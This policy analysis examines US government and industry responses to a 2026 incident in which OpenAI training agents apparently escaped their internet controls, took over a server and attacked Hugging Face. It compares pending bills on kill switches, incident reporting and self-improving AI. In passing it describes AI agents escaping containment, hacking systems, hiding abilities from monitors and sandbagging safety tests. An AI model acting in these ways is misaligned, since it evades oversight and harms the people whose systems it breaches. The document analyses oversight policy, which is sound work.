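|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Company action | July to September | Only OpenAI, which can end them | No |
| Pledges to admit outside evaluators | Company action | From 12 September | Nobody legally | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | 29 September | Nobody legally | Unclear |
| Practices from three federal agencies | Official guidance | 16 October | Nobody by itself | Unclear |
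| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Inquiry | Confirmed 30 September | Nobody until it leads to an order | Yes, according to Axios |
| Senate hearing on rogue AI | Inquiry | 30 September | Nobody | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 23 July | Nobody yet | Probably, as a draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 23 July | Nobody yet | Yes, as part of a June draft |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Bill | August | Nobody yet, and voluntary for labs if passed | Unclear |
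| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted law | Signed 6 July | Developers of the most capable models | Yes |
| California's September AI laws | Enacted law | September | The companies they cover | Probably, for the most part |
| US–China incident channel | Diplomacy | 25 September | Neither government | Unclear |

### Pauses and pledges

The companies reacted fastest. OpenAI stopped using the model mainly responsible for the breach, then paused some training for two weeks in August and held its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past its internet controls. OpenAI then said it would pause training and other tool-using work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic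 halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are the clearest effect of the incidents. They came within weeks and cost the companies revenue, since an unreleased model earns nothing. But they were partial, and each company could end its own pause at any time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

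In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for embedded outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. ANI reported that Altman agreed and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

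The agreement was broader than the commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, which each could do alone. Coordinating the pace required rivals to act together, and praising the essay did not commit anyone to do that. It's also unclear how much the breach influenced the essay. Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and he could have seen that from inside Anthropic even if no agent had escaped.

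### Agreements, guidance and inquiries

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have some force, because a company that ignored it might annoy a president whose administration approves chip exports.

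Even a voluntary accord was a change for this White House, which in February had opposed a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The administration helped stop the bill even though a fellow Republican had written it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). But the change was limited. At the start of September, US officials were still urging other G20 members to take a hands-off approach to AI (Sabin, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

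The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued their practices on 16 October. Guidance like this can gain force later if contracts or regulations require it, and a House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would use federal contracts in this way. According to Sabin, the bill would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents, including tamper-proof logs and a continuous inventory of every agent. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

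The inventory might do more than any other proposal to make weak replicators easier to recognise, because a company with a complete list of its agents has a good reason to investigate one that isn't on it. It would not help reveal progress inside a lab, where the agents doing the research would all be on the list.

The FTC, which polices unfair business practices, can eventually obtain binding orders against companies. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. A private lawsuit is more clearly linked to the breach. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access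 law. The group wants a court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Abroad, the main result was a channel between the United States and China for discussing AI incidents, which Washington announced on 25 September after Trump met Xi Jinping. Like the first Chernobyl convention, it is meant to let governments tell each other when something has gone wrong, but it isn't a treaty. It also gives neither side a reason to report a lab that has made a lot of progress without an accident.

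### What the AI Kill Switch Act would catch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives two days after OpenAI announced its role in the breach. They cited the breach, but it almost certainly did not prompt them to write the bill. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

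The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and suspend particular users. They would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it, and the department could then order them to restrict the system or shut it down. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing in the first half of 2026, so a company of that size might treat the lower fine as a cost of doing business, but it could hardly treat the higher one that way.

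Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers incidents such as a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding an ability from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover such an incident.

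The wording gives OpenAI's lawyers a good but not certain argument. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and a test whose agents have reached the internet is arguably no longer controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could say that a test remains a test after the agents escape. The department couldn't fix this by itself, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year but gives it no power to update the definition of an incident.

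The bill might have covered the OpenAI agents that had reached the internet by 26 May, because they were in training runs and training may not count as testing. If going online without permission counted as pursuing an unintended goal, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. Deliberately doing badly on a safety test is one of the behaviours people most fear from a scheming model, but the bill would not cover it, because the model would be hiding its ability during structured testing.

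The bill could apply to a model that a lab keeps to itself, although Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems offered to third parties. A company falls under the bill if it sells access to a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and if the company earned at least $500 million from that technology the year before. It must then be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". That clause doesn't mention sales, and "covered technology" means any system above the $100 million threshold. OpenAI could therefore qualify through its public models and have to be able to stop its private ones too.

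The narrow reading would exempt even a new public model until the year after it had earned $500 million, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted. A court might still prefer that reading, and a lab that sold little or nothing would be exempt under either one.

Even under a broad reading, the bill would reveal little about a lab's progress. Concealment counts as an incident only when an AI system hides something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. A company that kept a powerful model secret from the public would not violate the bill.

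The bill would help somewhat against weak replicators. If thousands of personality replicators were buying access to a commercial model, Homeland Security could identify the pattern, and the seller would have to be able to cut them off. The bill would not help against copies of an open model on stolen computers, because no company would be running them.

Lieu told CNBC in August that continuing hacks by rogue agents made the bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January. Lieu could then reintroduce it from a stronger position, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

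### What the FRONTIER Act would catch

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day as Lieu's bill. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties grow with the size of the developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

Its exception for tests is much narrower, covering only models that deceive their developers during evaluations designed to provoke deception. Loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" even during a test, so the Hugging Face breach would probably count, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred.

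That deadline would not have changed how the breach itself was disclosed, because OpenAI announced its role a day after contacting Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. It might have mattered earlier, when OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server. If they had recognised this as a loss of control, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack. It is doubtful that they would have, since staff had already dismissed an alert about similar activity as part of a test.

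The bill would also require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, much as they do for California under SB 53. The largest would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards for both internal use and public products. The assessor would have access to unredacted records and report at least twice a year.

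According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Lieu's bill lets the government give orders only after an incident, so this is the only power in either bill that could stop a dangerous model before it caused one.

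The two powers might conflict. The summary describes the Commerce Secretary's orders as the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a lab could use that clause to challenge a shutdown order from Homeland Security.

| Event | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | Probably excluded as testing, but arguable | Probably reportable within 72 hours |
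| Agents in training reach the internet without permission | Possibly reportable within 15 days | Possibly reportable within 72 hours |
| A model hides its ability on a safety test | Excluded | Reportable if it materially raises catastrophic risk and the test wasn't designed to provoke deception |
| A lab's research doubles in speed without an accident | Not covered | No incident report, and the risk summaries need not give the pace |
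| Ownerless agents run a small open model | Too cheap to count, and no company to order | Probably below the computing threshold |

The fourth row describes the hidden danger, which neither bill as introduced would reliably expose. An assessor with full access might well notice that research had doubled in speed, but would report this to the developer and the government. The bill also requires the assessor to judge whether the lab's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, rather than whether research has sped up.

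The assessments would also start slowly. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and officials took the full 180 days allowed to write the licensing rules. Even if they licensed an assessor the day the rules appeared, the largest labs would have another year to hire one, until about 18 months after enactment. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

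### From escaped agents to self-improvement

The next version of Trahan's bill may do more. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* cites a Politico report that she was adding rules that would require labs to disclose self-improvement and have it audited. If she succeeds, a bill whose sponsors cited escaped agents will also cover a danger that can arise without an escape. Sceptics about warning shots doubt that legislators would move from one danger to the other.

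It is not yet clear how strong the requirements would be. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but the full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A rule that made labs publish a measure like METR's would be much stronger than one that let them send officials a confidential paragraph.

Other legislators had connected the two dangers earlier. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in August. Whitesides first mentioned systems that had broken out of their tests, then turned directly to machines that train machines, where he said "small glitches can snowball into major security risks fast".

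Their bill would have a NIST centre track how well AI can do AI research. Federal evaluators could ask labs for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. Outsiders lack this kind of information. Labs could refuse to take part, though, so the government would probably learn less about those with more to hide.

The same leap came up at the Senate hearing on 30 September. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the year's incidents "our warning shots" and said labs could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Kokotajlo, who had asked LessWrong in 2020 what a plausible warning shot would look like, described companies putting AI in charge of building the AI that builds more AI. Several senators responded by asking what China would do. Others were more interested in liability. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, suggested that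 companies should have to pay for damage their AI systems cause.

That kind of liability would make labs more careful about break-ins, because the victims can sue. It would give labs little reason to report that their research had sped up if this had injured nobody.

Legislators also had reasons besides the breach to focus on self-improvement. Whitesides said his bill was also a response to the lab employees' July statement about automated AI development. Trahan's summary came about two weeks after METR published its findings on Anthropic. The breach may have drawn the legislators' attention, but employees and evaluators gave them more direct information about the danger inside the labs than any agent's escape could.

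### What was already moving

A lot of AI policy was under way before July. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, on the safety of the most capable models, five days before the attack began. The White House had issued an order in early June asking for early access to AI models. Two days after that order, Trahan and Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages. The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft, which already required large developers to tell the government about critical safety incidents, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports.

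A House bill drafted before the breach covers near misses. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in a draft dated 23 June, would require companies to report some serious incidents that were likely to happen but were prevented only by luck or somebody else's conduct. Research suggests that people tend to find near misses reassuring, so requiring companies to report them is useful.

California legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so most of the bills the governor signed in September probably began well before the breach, although legislators could amend them through August. A few extra bills after the events of July would also be hard to detect because states already consider so many AI bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

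The FRONTIER Act changed between June and July. The June draft covered only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a lab with rich investors and no products could have escaped it. The July bill dropped the revenue test for its basic duties, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours. The breach may not explain these changes, because the sponsors probably settled most of them before they knew that OpenAI's agents were involved. They had been asking for criticism since early June, and their text is from 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement.

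After July, too, there were other reasons to regulate AI. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew attention to the risk of extinction. Trahan had been warning about jobs as well as safety since June, and the June draft had a part on the workforce. Local anger about data centres, which was unrelated to rogue agents, gave politicians another reason to be tough on AI companies.

Some of these causes got further in Congress. In November, while the AI safety bills were still in committee, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a broad bill on permits for energy projects and other construction. Common Dreams' *Will House Democrats Fight BAAJA, the Permitting Reform Bill* quotes one of the bill's architects as saying that it would make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, though environmental groups strongly dispute that the bill holds the industry to account.

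After reports in late October that Nvidia's chief executive had been close to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, politicians in both parties pushed for tighter controls on chip exports. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. The timing doesn't prove that the scandal caused the rule. But the department could act on worries about spying because it already regulated exports, while no federal department had similar authority over research inside AI labs.

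### What voters thought

Most Americans wanted more regulation before the incidents. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026 in which 65 percent of respondents, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind unless the same question was asked again after July, but it does show that a lack of public support had not been holding legislators back.

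The midterm elections of 3 November are weak evidence too. Lau and colleagues report that over half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres "weighed heavily on their choice of candidates". That is a paraphrase, and the pollster's own wording could matter. But the reported answer combines AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill would give the same answer as one who feared losing control of AI. We therefore can't tell how many voters had rogue agents in mind, or what any of them wanted the government to do.

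Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given the party a mandate to act on AI, but that it is still unclear how it will act. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

### Was it a policy window?

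The incidents arguably opened a window for new policy. They gave legislators a vivid problem just after Trahan and Obernolte had drafted a solution, and the election then put Trahan's party in charge. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help establish what caused each new incident and advise Congress on its response. If that works, a group of legislators may be ready to ask who owns the next agent that has no known owner.

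But Congress hadn't acted by early December, and attention was already shifting. The committees planning to summon technology executives that month wanted to hear about Nvidia. Several of the other responses could make people feel that somebody had dealt with the problem. A senator who doesn't want to vote for the FRONTIER Act can point to the accord, the new practices and the companies' pauses, although none of them would require a lab to disclose that its research had doubled in speed.

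Opponents of new rules think overregulation is the greater danger. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption, though the figure depends on the CCIA's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, said in a debate on 1 December that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a reasonable objection to some state laws, but a much weaker one to duties that apply to a handful of companies spending billions of dollars a year.

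As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have addressed the complaint by barring states from imposing their own new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic risk. Trahan's new version would let stronger state laws stand. The first approach gives companies one set of rules but makes it harder to fix a federal law that turns out to be too weak. That matters because the technology may change a great deal before Congress returns to the subject.

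The objection about China came up repeatedly at the Senate hearing. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. He may be right, but the government could control rogue agents and still race to automate AI research.

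The objection is a strong argument against a one-sided pause but not against a reporting rule. Telling officials every three months how fast a lab's models are improving would slow its research very little, and would help the government judge how far ahead of China the lab was.

The new majority can't settle these arguments alone. Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and then the signature of a president who has promised never to "stifle" AI. Overriding his veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. That would probably get a stronger bill through the House but make the bill much less likely to become law before 2029.
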